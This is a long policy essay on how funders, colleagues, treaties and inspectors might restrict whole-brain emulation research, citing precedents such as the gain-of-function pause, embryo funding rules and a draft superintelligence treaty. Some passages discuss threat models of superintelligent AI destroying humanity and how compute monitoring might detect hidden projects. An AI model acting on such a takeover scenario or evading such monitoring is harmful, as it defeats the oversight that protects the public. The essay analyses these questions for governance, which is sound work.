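One project from the Foresight workshop sought about $10 million to "upload" a mouse without fully understanding its brain. The researchers would record the animal's whole life on video and audio, use machine learning to infer an artificial network that behaved like it, then scan the brain and test the copy against the live mouse. The responses below illustrate what a funder could decide about such a project, but nobody has proposed them for this one.

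The funder could refuse the proposal. This requires no money or expertise in monitoring, but another donor could easily provide the $10 million. Refusal works better when the main funders have agreed on it beforehand and said so publicly, because applicants then have fewer places to apply and less reason to prepare such proposals.

A funder could pay for the research but attach conditions. The contract might require an independent welfare check before the software runs and encrypted storage of the model, and forbid the laboratory to transfer the model's learning rules to AI companies. These terms bind only the people who sign, and the laboratory keeps its knowledge when the grant ends. Paying in installments would let the funder withhold the remaining money after a violation.

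A large funder can also apply its conditions to a whole institution. A 2014 US policy on dual-use research with 15 dangerous pathogens and toxins required universities that took federal money for life sciences to review such research even when a private donor paid for it. A university is unlikely to risk its federal grants for a $10 million mouse project, but the threat of losing grants would not deter a startup that had never received one.

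Funders could also pay for the safer work first (fidelity tests, security and research on worms and flies) and postpone work on mice. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend much the same order for scientific reasons, since complete data on small animals would show which biological details matter before anyone spent heavily on mammals. The field would therefore give up less under this restriction than under any other. But it is hard to decide which work is safer, as the dispute over connectomics shows.

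The funder could also require ethics review. An ordinary animal-research committee would ask about the live mouse but not the software, so the funder would have to add a question about the software to the application form. This would be easy to do, but a committee with no experience of emulation might approve everything.

Zanichelli and colleagues want more of the work to move from university laboratories to startups and focused research organizations, which are nonprofits set up to solve one technical problem. University ethics committees would no longer oversee the work that moved. However, a focused research organization often depends on one or two donors, who could impose their own conditions.

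### What the researchers proposed

Thirty people attended the workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023 to discuss whether they could speed up emulation enough to make the arrival of powerful AI safer. They also discussed restraint. Sandberg urged the field to consider ethics and security early. Lisa Thiergart, an AI safety researcher, stressed the need to keep some technical insights confidential. Participants also wanted standards for recognizing sentience in emulations, and worried about failed uploads, stolen data and mistreatment. They acknowledged that understanding the core of human cognition might speed up AI.

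None of the recorded proposals would have refused or paused funding. The participants voted to give development grants of $3,000 to a survey of scanning methods, $2,000 to an attempt to emulate the simplest possible set of neurons, and $1,000 to a study of how brain-computer interfaces might help AI safety. None of the eight projects they considered was mainly about the ethics or security of emulation. Researchers like these would probably accept review and some secrecy, but someone else would have to refuse to fund their work.

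### A pause on virus experiments

The US government has withheld funding to stop research before. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function research, here meaning experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous to mammals. It also asked scientists who already had grants for such work to stop voluntarily. Two teams had caused alarm in 2011 by making bird flu spread through the air between ferrets, and earlier in 2014 federal laboratories had mishandled samples of anthrax and flu.

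The pause halted 21 projects. NIH later let ten of them resume, five on flu and five on MERS, where scientists needed infected animals to test treatments. The government had defined the restricted work too broadly, so it made exceptions. An emulation pause would also need a way to grant exceptions, because a study of how neurons learn might advance emulation, dementia research, or both.

In December 2017 the Department of Health and Human Services ended the pause and introduced a special review for work that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Over the next five years officials referred only a handful of projects for this review. Critics complained that the agency paying for the research also decided which projects needed review.

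Another weakness is that a funder may depend on the recipient to report what happens in a distant laboratory, even when the grant's conditions are clear and measurable. NIH gave a grant to EcoHealth Alliance, a New York nonprofit that shared the money with the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China. NIH required EcoHealth to report immediately if an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original. In 2021 NIH told Congress that EcoHealth had failed to promptly report an experiment in which infected mice became sicker than expected. EcoHealth disputed this.

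A stricter policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed an executive order that suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research until officials had written a replacement policy. It also ended such funding in China, Iran and other countries with inadequate oversight. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal life-science grants for up to five years. The order called for a separate strategy on research done without federal money, and for proposed legislation if the government lacked the power to control it.

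A government can quickly halt work it funds. The first pause lasted three years because most of the affected laboratories had no comparable source of money. In brain emulation, however, a wealthy donor can replace a lost grant for research on a fly or mouse brain, and many of the people modeling how neurons learn need little more than salaries and computers.

### Embryos and private money

Congress has restricted federal funding for embryo research since 1996 through the Dickey-Wicker amendment, a clause in the annual budget of the Department of Health and Human Services. It forbids the department to pay for creating human embryos for research, or for research that destroys them. The amendment does not restrict privately funded research.

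Two years later James Thomson at the University of Wisconsin became the first to isolate human embryonic stem cells, using money from the company Geron and a laboratory separate from his federally funded one. In 1999 the department's lawyers concluded that the cells were not embryos, so the government could fund research on them once someone else had destroyed the embryo. President Bush limited that funding to existing cell lines in 2001, and California's voters responded in 2004 by approving $3 billion of state money. President Obama removed Bush's limit in 2009, but the amendment remains.

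The amendment served its purpose of keeping taxpayers from paying for a practice that many of them considered wrong. It also made the research slower and more expensive, because laboratories had to buy duplicate equipment and keep separate accounts. But private laboratories carried on with the research, and the amendment gave federal officials no right to inspect them. Britain's licensing system gives inspectors that right regardless of who funds the work.

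A similar clause for emulation might forbid federal spending on scanning a human brain to run a copy. A company could still make the scan, and government lawyers might decide that a federally funded scientist could study the resulting model, as they did with stem cells. Legislators could therefore accept the clause if they mainly want to avoid public complicity, but should prefer a license if they mainly want to protect emulated people.

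### MIT and Nectome

The precedent closest to emulation involved no government order. Nectome, a startup cofounded by Robert McIntyre, had developed a chemical method of preserving brains that kept their synapses visible. In March 2018 MIT Technology Review reported that the company planned to offer the procedure, which would be fatal, to terminally ill people in the hope that someone could later recover their memories. Customers were paying refundable $10,000 deposits to join a waiting list.

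Nectome had won a federal grant of about $960,000, part of which went to the group of Edward Boyden, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Other neuroscientists complained that MIT was lending its reputation to an unproven promise that might encourage people to die early. Within weeks MIT said it would end its agreement with the company. It explained that nobody knew whether any method preserved everything that memory depends on, or whether anyone could recreate a person's consciousness.

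MIT did this without a new rule and much faster than a regulator could have, and its decision deprived Nectome of a valuable endorsement. But the company survived, and McIntyre spoke at the Foresight workshop five years later. According to the Foresight Institute, he thought scientists could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million, and that human uploading might be possible within five years.

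MIT objected to what Nectome was promising customers, not to brain mapping. Expansion microscopy, which has done much to reduce the expected cost of a connectome, came from Boyden's own laboratory. Universities can fairly easily refuse to be associated with a dubious business, but they would find it much harder to give up a method that is also useful in medicine.

### Mirror bacteria

Biologists have shown more restraint over mirror bacteria, which nobody has made yet. Many biological molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, and all known organisms use the same form of each. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that immune systems might not recognize mirror bacteria and natural predators might not be able to digest them, so the bacteria could spread widely and kill people, animals and plants.

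The signatories recommended that nobody create mirror bacteria, and that funders make clear they would not support the work, unless convincing evidence of safety emerged. They wanted research on individual mirror molecules, which may make useful drugs, to continue. The signatories included scientists who had been working toward a mirror cell, such as Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up that goal. Further meetings have followed in several countries, and more scientists have supported the commitment.

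This shows that scientists can turn against a technology well before it exists, since the authors thought a mirror bacterium was probably at least a decade away. But they gave up little, because most of the medical benefits come from mirror molecules and don't require a living mirror cell. In brain emulation research, the main attraction is the emulation itself, and many of the people closest to building one want to succeed. The commitment is also too recent to have faced a serious test.

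A closer equivalent would be a public pledge not to run a human emulation until there is an agreed way to protect it. Researchers could sign without giving up their present work, and funders could require grantees to sign. The pledge would not satisfy people whose main concern is partial emulation.

### Can stigma delay research?

An opponent of emulation research argued in a 2026 exchange with Byrnes that informal pressure could achieve much more than this. The opponent said that treaties, professional norms, stigma and public opinion might together considerably delay dangerous AI research, including the brain research that could supply it with methods. On this view, colleagues can make a scientist afraid to publish work on how the cortex learns, and ashamed of doing it, even though nobody can stop the scientist thinking about it. The pressure could gain valuable time, though it would not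 last forever.

Byrnes doubts that the pressure could become strong enough. A permanent halt would require stopping basic research related to AI everywhere on Earth, which he considers extremely unlikely. He says that people are still allowed to do basic research that could lead to cheap uranium enrichment or homemade plagues, and that nobody has the job of checking. He adds that the United States once tried to control the export of an algorithm and failed, both in practice and in court.

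These comparisons are somewhat overstated. In 2001 the US government classified an Australian company's laser method of enriching uranium, although private money had paid for its development. The algorithm case concerned export rules for encryption software. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that the rules violated free speech, but the court withdrew that decision to rehear the case, and the government relaxed the rules before the court could rule again. Still, encryption spread despite the controls, which supports Byrnes's practical point.

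Byrnes also observes that people have warned about dangerous AI since Alan Turing's time, and that almost nobody listened until it seemed close. He thinks that even now people will accept limits only on the kind of AI they expect soon. Scientists acted early on mirror bacteria, which is a partial counterexample. They may have been able to because few careers and companies depended on the result.

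Byrnes's most persuasive objection is that researchers will relabel their work. People trying to invent more powerful kinds of AI already describe it in terms that sound like safety work, such as "robustness", "controllability" and "interpretability". Those who dislike today's language models can also present themselves as allies of campaigners who want to halt those models. Byrnes thinks most of these researchers are sincere, and compares them to environmentalists who harm their own cause by opposing nuclear power. Their sincerity makes the problem worse, because people who believe their own claims are more likely to convince colleagues and officials.

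His opponent concedes that the norms would need extreme skepticism toward such claims, which would be hard to achieve. This problem is especially serious for emulation. The Foresight workshop presented emulation as a contribution to AI safety, and a laboratory that wanted to avoid the word "emulation" could describe the same experiments as research on memory disorders. A funder would therefore have to judge a project mainly by what its results would let other people do, rather than by its stated purpose.

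Stigma should work best against research that needs many willing participants. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that scanning a human brain in one year would take 1,000 to 2,000 people just to process the tissue, and the project would also need a donor and probably a hospital. Any of them might refuse to take part in work their profession condemned. Stigma should be less effective against a group of 20 specialists with $500 million and a plan to find the cortex's learning rule, because the group needs far less cooperation and its investors already approve of the work.

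## What would an international treaty need?

Funders and colleagues can pressure only people who depend on them, and a developer can escape a national law by sending its software abroad. A treaty would commit many countries to the same rule, leaving developers few places to go. Each member would still have to pass its own law, as the US Congress did in 1998 to apply the chemical weapons treaty to American companies.

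Nobody appears to have published a draft treaty on brain emulation. The closest texts are a 2013 proposal for emerging technologies in general and several recent drafts that would halt development of the most advanced AI.

### One treaty for several technologies

Wilson and Baum (2013) start from the same problem, that work can move, in *How to Create an International Treaty for Emerging Technologies*, published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, an American think tank. They want a single treaty for technologies such as bioengineering, nanotechnology, AI and geoengineering, because these raise many of the same policy problems and scientists can develop any of them almost anywhere. They do not mention brain emulation, but the reasoning fits it well.

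Most of their article is about how to bring about such a treaty. The UN General Assembly is the usual source of global treaties, but only a member country or certain UN bodies can put an item on its agenda. The World Health Organization had produced just one treaty, on tobacco, and AI lies outside its mandate. UNESCO works on the ethics of new technology but generally prefers non-binding texts. The OECD had only 34 members, all of them developed countries.

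Wilson and Baum therefore lean toward a new international body that would first study the benefits, risks and ethics of these technologies and later draft a treaty. One of their models is the International Union for Conservation of Nature, a network of governments and private groups that drafted the convention on trade in endangered species.

Events since 2013 mostly support that assessment. UNESCO did take up neurotechnology, and its 2025 Recommendation is not binding. The General Assembly created a scientific panel in August 2025, but it covers only AI.

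A combined treaty would save governments effort. Wilson and Baum report "treaty fatigue" among governments, some of which lack the staff to administer more agreements. Diplomats could add emulation as an annex instead of calling a separate conference on a technology that does not exist. But every added technology brings its own opponents. The UN's attempt at a cloning treaty produced only a non-binding declaration after governments tied a widely supported ban to a disputed one, and a dispute over geoengineering could delay a rule on emulation in the same way.

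### Would a superintelligence treaty cover emulation?

Campaigners have since drafted treaties on AI alone. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, using principles from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has drafted a much more detailed treaty. This nonprofit expects superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, to cause human extinction if anyone builds it with present methods. Scher presented an early version of the draft in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* (August 2025), and Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published the full text in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (November 2025).

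The United States and China would lead the agreement. It would prohibit training an AI with more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and require approval above 10²². Any cluster of AI chips with more computing power or memory than 16 Nvidia H100 processors would have to be kept in a declared facility, where inspectors could check what it was being used for. The agreement would also restrict research that would make powerful AI much cheaper to train.

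Its definition of AI is "a computational system that performs tasks requiring cognition, planning, learning, or taking actions". An emulated person would do all of these things, and the text makes no exception for emulations. Scher and colleagues concede that the definition may be too broad, but the examples they want to exclude are spellcheckers and image recognition. The companion draft's *Article II* defines AI in the same words, so an emulation would count as AI under either text.

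A whole-brain emulation would usually not count as superintelligence, which the agreement defines as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. One emulation of an ordinary person could not do that, though a million fast copies of a gifted strategist might. But the agreement presumes that anyone who develops AI beyond its limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence, so it matters less whether an emulation meets the definition.

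The chip rule would cover emulations of mammals. Assuming ten bytes per synapse, as before, a human emulation would take up 4,300 terabytes, or the memory of about 54,000 H100s. A mouse emulation would need about 44 H100s, well above the limit of 16. The fruit fly model is small enough that the rule would not cover it.

It is less clear whether the training limits apply. The agreement defines a "training run" as any process that optimizes an AI's parameters by a search or learning method. As with the EU's AI Act, a strict inspector could count an emulation's ordinary learning as training. At the rate of computation assumed earlier, an emulation would then need official approval after about six and a half hours and would become illegal after 27 days. A lawyer could argue that living does not count as optimization. An emulation without plasticity would avoid the problem, since the agreement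 allows people to run finished models.

If she did count as a training run, the inspection rules would be alarming. Developers must give officials supervised access to all their training data, which would include the scan of her brain, and hand over saved states of the model on request. That is a sensible way to check a language model, but here it would let an international agency demand a copy of a person.

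Most brain research would stay legal, because the agreement allows scientific and medical work that does not advance general intelligence. But an experiment that revealed how the cortex learns so efficiently could fall under the ban on cheaper training methods, an outcome opponents of partial emulation would want. The commentary lists connectomics and brain-inspired AI as fields that members might restrict later if they seemed likely to lead to superintelligence. In an emergency, the head of the technical body could impose such a restriction immediately for 30 days. Extending it would require the agreement of both the United States and China. Byrnes would consider connectomics a poor target because he thinks the dangerous knowledge is the brain's learning rule, not its wiring map.

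Later work has not settled this boundary. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) uses the same agreement to study how inspectors might check a research ban, but sets aside the question of which research the ban should cover. An emulation project could apply for one of the agreement's exemptions, which include medical technology, but either superpower could veto the exemption. The agreement would therefore restrict human emulation quite severely, though mostly unintentionally, and would give the emulated person no protection.

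### Four older treaties

A treaty on emulation would need to specify what it bans and permits, how members check on each other, what they gain by joining, what happens to violators, and how the limits can change. Four existing treaties handle these parts very differently.

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), in force since 1975, bans germ weapons, and the Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC), in force since 1997, bans chemical ones. The Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, lets five countries keep nuclear weapons and commits all other members not to acquire them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, such as the CFCs once common in refrigerators and spray cans. The last row of the table describes an invented treaty design.

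| Treaty | Banned and permitted | Checks | Gain from joining | Response to violations | Changing the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BWC | Weapons banned; peaceful and protective work permitted | No inspectors | Promise of scientific exchange | Complaint to the UN Security Council | Formal amendment |
| CWC | Weapons banned; industry, medicine and defense research permitted | Declarations and inspections | Trade in listed chemicals | Loss of rights, sanctions, referral to the UN | Quick procedure for the lists |
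| NPT | New nuclear states banned; civilian nuclear power permitted | Safeguards inspections | Peaceful nuclear technology | Referral to the Security Council | Formal amendment, never used |
| Montreal Protocol | Named chemicals phased out; essential uses permitted | National reports | Trade, and money for poorer members | Help first, then loss of privileges | A vote can speed up the phase-out |
| Emulation | Unlicensed and military running of human emulations banned; brain mapping and small partial models permitted | Declarations and inspections | Shared brain data and access to members' markets | Supervised pause, then trade measures | A vote for model limits; amendment to add research |

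### Definition and exceptions

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans any germs that a country holds in types or quantities that peaceful work cannot justify, rather than listing specific germs. It therefore covers genetically engineered germs, although scientists were only beginning to splice genes when governments signed it. However, purposes are hard to inspect, since the same fermenter can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon. The Chemical Weapons Convention (CWC) has a similar general rule but also lists specific chemicals, so inspectors can check the quantities of each.

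An emulation treaty could combine a general rule with a list of specific cases. The rule would require members to ban running a copy of a human brain without a license. The list would name measurable cases, such as a model that reproduces more than a tenth of a scanned human cortex neuron by neuron. The treaty would leave emulated animals to national law. They may well suffer, but governments disagree even about live mice, and a treaty that had to settle that question first might never be finished.

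A treaty meant to prevent armies of loyal copies should have no military exception, even for defensive research. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets each member keep up to a tonne of the most dangerous chemicals for purposes such as testing gas masks. A similar cap would be much less secure for emulations, because an army allowed one emulated officer for research could make a thousand copies of that officer overnight.

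### Checking on members

The Soviet Union helped found the BWC and then violated it with a program that employed tens of thousands of people and developed weapons from anthrax, plague and smallpox. Part of the program was Biopreparat, a network of nominally civilian institutes that the government ran from the 1970s. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and the government blamed bad meat. The outside world learned how large the program was only after a senior scientist defected in 1989. Ken Alibek, a former deputy head of Biopreparat, later said that he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too.

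Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system for the Biological Weapons Convention, until the United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would expose company secrets without catching cheats. Inspections of emulation research would face the same difficulty, because many of the tools are ordinary laboratory and computing equipment.

Under the CWC, members declare their relevant plants and inspectors visit them. A member can also demand a challenge inspection of any suspicious site in another member's territory, which goes ahead unless three-quarters of the treaty's executive council votes to stop it. No member has ever used this power, perhaps because an inspection that found nothing would embarrass the member that requested it. Under the superintelligence agreement, the council must instead approve each inspection by consensus. Its only initial members are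 the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself. Scher and colleagues rely on the two countries' intelligence services to make up for this.

Inspectors who visit only declared sites can miss secret programs. Iraq ran a secret weapons program while it was an NPT member in good standing, and inspectors uncovered it after the 1991 Gulf War. The International Atomic Energy Agency responded in 1997 with a stronger model agreement that lets inspectors look for undeclared material. Members of an emulation treaty could declare every laboratory that scans whole human brains and every computer large enough to run an emulation, and accept CWC-style challenge inspections elsewhere, though access alone would not ensure that inspectors could detect a violation.

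### Reasons to join

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty offered help with nuclear power to countries without nuclear weapons if they accepted inspections. Scher and colleagues copy this bargain in their proposed treaty, which would let members own AI chips under supervision and deny them to everyone else.

An emulation treaty has less to offer members at first. It could share brain maps, scanning machines and the results of licensed medical studies, but anyone can already download some brain maps, such as the fruit fly's connectome. Restricting such data to members would give countries a reason to join, but it would also harm science.

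The Montreal Protocol could be a model for a treaty on emulation. Its members stopped trading CFCs with countries outside the treaty, so those countries risked losing suppliers and customers. Richer members also paid poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. If most large economies refused to buy work done by unlicensed emulations, a company that moved abroad would have a much smaller market.

The protocol was also easier to accept because companies were finding replacements for CFCs. Scher warns that AI would be harder, putting the CFC market at around $10 billion when governments signed, against $4 trillion for Nvidia's shares alone. The comparison is loose because it sets a market's size against a company's value, but the AI industry is plainly much bigger. Emulation has no customers yet, so in this respect it is closer to CFCs, or even easier to restrict. For some purposes it also has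 substitutes, as other AI could do an emulated accountant's job. But a dying person who hoped to survive as software would have no substitute, and might be willing to travel to a country outside the treaty.

### Penalties and changes

Countries that violate existing treaties face rather weak penalties. Syria used chemical weapons after it joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and the other members did not suspend its voting rights until 2021. North Korea withdrew from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a bomb in 2006 and has kept its arsenal despite UN sanctions.

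The superintelligence agreement goes much further and, if sanctions fail, allows members to sabotage or bomb a facility that is developing superintelligence. Doing this to a data center that runs emulations would be perverse, because it could kill the people the treaty was meant to protect while copies stored elsewhere survived. A better first step would be a supervised pause, in which inspectors would seal the stored emulations but could not copy or delete them. Trade measures could follow if the government refused. The treaty would also need rules for emulations in a country that withdraws. Scher and colleagues require a departing member to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large chip clusters. A country leaving an emulation treaty could likewise use its notice period to transfer its emulations to a licensed facility elsewhere, if they agreed to go.

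Limits on emulation will need to change as the technology does. NPT members have never amended their treaty, and BWC members adapt theirs mainly through non-binding decisions at a conference every five years. The CWC has a faster way to change its lists of chemicals, which members used in 2019 to add the Novichok family to the strictest list after the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England. Under the Montreal Protocol, a two-thirds vote can speed up the phase-out of a listed chemical and bind every member, including those that voted against it, but adding a new chemical takes an amendment that each government must ratify.

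This division would suit emulation. A vote could lower the permitted share of a human cortex from a tenth to a twentieth if smaller pieces turned out to matter. Restricting a whole field such as connectomics would require an amendment, so no official could quickly shut down ordinary neuroscience.

### When would countries keep their word?

Governments will keep a treaty only while they prefer keeping it to breaking it, whatever its text says. Suppose two rival countries with the same preferences each decide whether to hold back or to build human emulations, and rate the possible outcomes from 0 to 5. The ratings are invented.

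| The rival's choice | Hold back | Build, if the country prefers that nobody builds | Build, if the country wants to be first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds back | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Builds | 0 | 2 | 2 |

A country that prefers that nobody builds scores 4 if both it and its rival hold back, 3 if it builds alone, 2 if both build, and 0 if it holds back while its rival builds in secret. If both countries have these preferences, neither has a reason to break the treaty as long as it is fairly sure the other is complying. If p is the chance that the rival is complying, holding back scores 4p on average and building scores 3p + 2(1 − p), so holding back is better only if p is greater than two-thirds. Inspections can provide that confidence, which Alibek's colleagues never got from the BWC if he was right about them.

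Restraint fails if each country wants to be first. A country that builds scores 5 instead of 4 if its rival holds back, and 2 instead of 0 if its rival also builds. Both therefore build and score 2, although both would have scored 4 if both had held back. Trust does not help, because even a country that is certain its rival will keep its word still gains by cheating.

But penalties can help. Suppose other members catch half of all violators and withdraw trade worth 3 points from each one they catch. A country that builds then expects to lose 1.5 points, which reduces the reward for building alone from 5 to 3.5. A country now does better by holding back if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to comply.

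Supporters of a superintelligence treaty believe they are in an even easier position. Scher argues that nuclear weapons give their owner an advantage, while a superintelligence that did not share human goals would kill its builder along with everyone else. Miotti (2026), in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence*, likewise argues that no country has an interest in building AI that could wipe out humanity. A government that accepted this would not want to build one first. The argument doesn't apply to emulation, because a copy of a loyal official would probably not destroy the state that made it. In this respect emulations are more like nuclear weapons, and a treaty against them could be harder to maintain.

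The temptation to break a treaty would grow as emulations became cheaper. A country would lose little by waiting while emulations cost far more than human workers, but being first could be worth a great deal once they were cheap enough to staff an army or an economy. Governments could therefore agree more easily before the technology works, though they would have less reason to try.

### National brain projects and military research

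China approved a 15-year brain project in 2016 to understand cognition, diagnose brain disease and develop AI inspired by the brain. In 2021 the government set aside about five billion yuan, then roughly $750 million, for the project's first five years. Japan has been mapping the brain of the marmoset, a small monkey, since 2014. In the United States, IARPA paid for its map of mouse cortex in the hope of improving machine learning.

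None of these programs has announced the goal of running a human emulation. The EU's Human Brain Project came closest, but it has closed. The programs are therefore evidence of competition in brain research and in AI that borrows from it, but not of a race to copy people. A treaty that banned only the running of human emulations would not require these governments to stop anything they are known to be doing. A treaty that also restricted brain mapping or experiments on learning would interfere with work they already fund for medical and economic reasons, which would give them an immediate motive to cheat.

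Military interest is a greater obstacle. According to the University of Basel's *From Healthcare to Warfare* (2018), armed forces have funded brain-computer interfaces, interrogation devices, and prototypes that alter soldiers' emotions, thinking and behavior. In December 2021 the US government restricted exports to China's Academy of Military Medical Sciences and 11 of its institutes, citing "purported brain-control weaponry" among its reasons. Although the announcement did not establish that such weapons existed, it showed that each side's brain research can look threatening to the other.

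Three Basel bioethicists oppose a ban on military neurotechnology because it could delay treatments for people with Alzheimer's disease or spinal injuries and lead militaries to experiment in secret. They recommend regulation and a code of conduct instead. Their medical argument is strong for brain implants, which a paralyzed patient and a pilot might both use, but weak for emulated soldiers, which would not benefit any patient. The risk of secret work applies to both technologies, and checking for secret emulations would mean letting foreign inspectors near military computers. Scher and colleagues suggest automated monitoring and fewer foreign visitors at sensitive sites, but rivals might reasonably distrust that compromise.

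### The United States and China

A treaty would need both the United States and China, which lead in AI and have large brain research programs. Their talks on AI have produced limited results. In 2024 they agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. Axios reported in September 2026 that they had also agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. The US government called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", while the Chinese statement called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue".

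Scher and colleagues describe a possible path to their agreement that starts with joint declarations and secure channels between officials and reaches binding limits only later. The two governments are near the beginning of that path. They have not accepted any limits on training AI or any inspections, and brain emulation does not appear to be on their agenda. If they negotiate limits on AI, they will have to define AI, and a definition as broad as the one in the superintelligence agreement would include emulated people unless somebody asked for separate rules.

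## Could restrictions be enforced?

Enforcing any restriction depends on detecting violations. Nuclear inspectors can look for enriched uranium, which takes a large plant to produce and has few other uses. Brain emulation has no equivalent material, since the only input that nobody can manufacture is a preserved human brain, and a project needs only one. A regulator would instead have to find a scarce machine or facility that the work requires. The two candidates are the microscopes that scan the brain and the computers that run the emulation.

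### Counting microscopes

A human brain fills about 1.2 million cubic millimeters, and tracing its synapses requires images with a resolution of about 15 nanometers. The 2026 analysis that priced an hour of emulation at $40,000 also measures this job in microscope-years, each the work of one microscope running nonstop for a year. The mouse figures for expansion microscopy below are the human figures divided by 2,400, the ratio of the two brains' volumes, on the assumption that the work grows in proportion to volume.

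| Method | Human brain (microscope-years) | Mouse brain (microscope-years) | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron microscopy | 190,000 | 80 | In use on pieces of mammalian brain |
| Expansion microscopy, as demonstrated | 900,000 | 375 | Tested on a thousandth of a cubic millimeter |
| Expansion microscopy with faster optics | 16,000 | 7 | The parts exist, but not as one working system |

A government would be unlikely to overlook a project to scan a human brain in one year. Even with the best expansion chemistry and a microscope that collects images 56 times as fast, the project would need 16,000 microscopes, with parts costing $1–2 billion. This estimate assumes that engineers can improve the faster microscope, which cannot yet resolve enough detail to trace neurons. Manufacturers now make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year, so the order would equal decades of production.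 The workforce would peak at 1,500 to 4,000 people, including those building the microscopes.

A slower project would be less conspicuous, and a regulator looking only for crash programs would miss it. The total amount of scanning stays the same, so 1,600 microscopes could scan the brain in ten years, with parts costing $100–200 million.

These estimates are rough. An AI model wrote most of the appendices that contain them, and at least one figure, the volume of tissue being processed, is a thousand times too large. Tissue blocks one millimeter wide that swell sixteenfold would be 1.6 centimeters wide, but the analysis gives 16 centimeters and concludes that the 6,500 blocks in process at any time would take up 10 to 20 rooms of racks. They would actually fill about 27 liters, so inspectors should look for the microscopes rather than for large stores of gel.

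The raw images would be harder to hide than the tissue. Even after strong compression, they would take up about ten exabytes (ten million terabytes), and the disks to store them would cost $100–500 million. An operator could delete images after tracing the neurons in them, but could not then check the tracing for mistakes, because the scan would have destroyed the brain.

Tracing neurons is a bigger obstacle today than any law. Zanichelli and colleagues put recent zebrafish work at roughly $100 a neuron, and at that rate a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion. In the cubic millimeter of human cortex that researchers have imaged, experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting the tracing of each neuron. At that pace a whole brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work from about 150 million people. The low scanning estimates make sense only if software does nearly all of this work.

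### Equipment with other uses

If every microscope suitable for brain emulation needed a license, thousands of medical laboratories would have to apply and the regulator would learn very little, because the equipment has many other uses. Hospitals use electron microscopes to diagnose kidney disease, and biologists use them to study viruses. The fast light microscopes in the estimate consist of a laser, optics, a camera and a moving stage, all of which manufacturers sell for other purposes. The gel that swells the tissue is closely related to the absorbent material in diapers.

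A rule based on quantity would work better, because no hospital needs hundreds of synapse-resolution microscopes. Suppose, for illustration, that anyone who controlled more than 100 of them had to register. Scanning a human brain with 100 of the optimized machines would take 160 years, so a project that meant to finish much sooner would have to register. Regulators would thus get warning of a human project without burdening ordinary medicine. They would get no warning of a mouse project, since 100 machines could scan a mouse brain in under a month.

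Building a functional model would give regulators even less to monitor. To learn how neurons change with experience, researchers could grow them from stem cells, stimulate them, preserve them at a chosen moment and measure the molecules inside. The analysis estimates that a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and require 60 microscopes and five automated culture systems. A drug company that screens compounds might own similar equipment. If learning the brain's rules took 100 million measurements, the cost would rise to $5–10 billion and the program would be easy to detect, but nobody knows which number of measurements is closer to what is needed. Either way, researchers would have to do most of the work only once, because people differ much more in their wiring than in the rules their neurons follow.

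### Counting processors

Running the finished emulation at natural speed would take about 20,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 10,000 to 40,000, according to the same analysis. (One H100-equivalent is the computing capacity of a single Nvidia H100, a processor widely used for AI.) The calculation starts from a scenario in the report by Zanichelli and colleagues, in which 86 billion neurons and 170 trillion synapses require 1.4 × 10¹⁹ operations a second. It adds long-term plasticity, which the scenario leaves out. It then greatly reduces the computation by updating a synapse only when a signal arrives, since neurons in the cortex fire only about one to five times a second.

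After that saving, about 5,000 processors could do the arithmetic. The rest are needed for their memory, because storing the state of the synapses takes between 1 and 3.5 petabytes (a petabyte is 1 million gigabytes) and one H100 holds 80 gigabytes. The low estimate assumes that developers can delete most of the weakest synapses without harming the emulation, which nobody has tested in a detailed brain simulation. The earlier figure of about 54,000 processors assumed more synapses per neuron.

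Zanichelli and colleagues also conclude that memory and the links between processors now limit large brain simulations more than processing speed does. Sandberg's 2014 Monte Carlo model includes only processing, because he expected sufficient storage to be available many years before sufficient processing power. Disk storage is cheap, but an emulation at natural speed needs memory that its processors can reach within microseconds. A regulator should therefore measure fast memory as well as operations, whereas the compute thresholds in current AI law cover only operations.

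A human emulation running on 20,000 H100s would draw about 14 megawatts before cooling, as much as more than 10,000 American homes. A load that size is easy to find but not unusual. According to the analysis, the world is expected to have about 40 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026, enough in principle for 2,000 human emulations. An emulation could therefore occupy part of a data center that also does lawful computing, and inspectors would have to find out what the processors were doing. An emulation might have a recognizable pattern of processor activity, since it would not use the circuits that AI training depends on most and would have to synchronize its processors 10,000 times per simulated second. Other scientific simulations share some of these features, so the pattern would justify an inspection but could not prove a violation.

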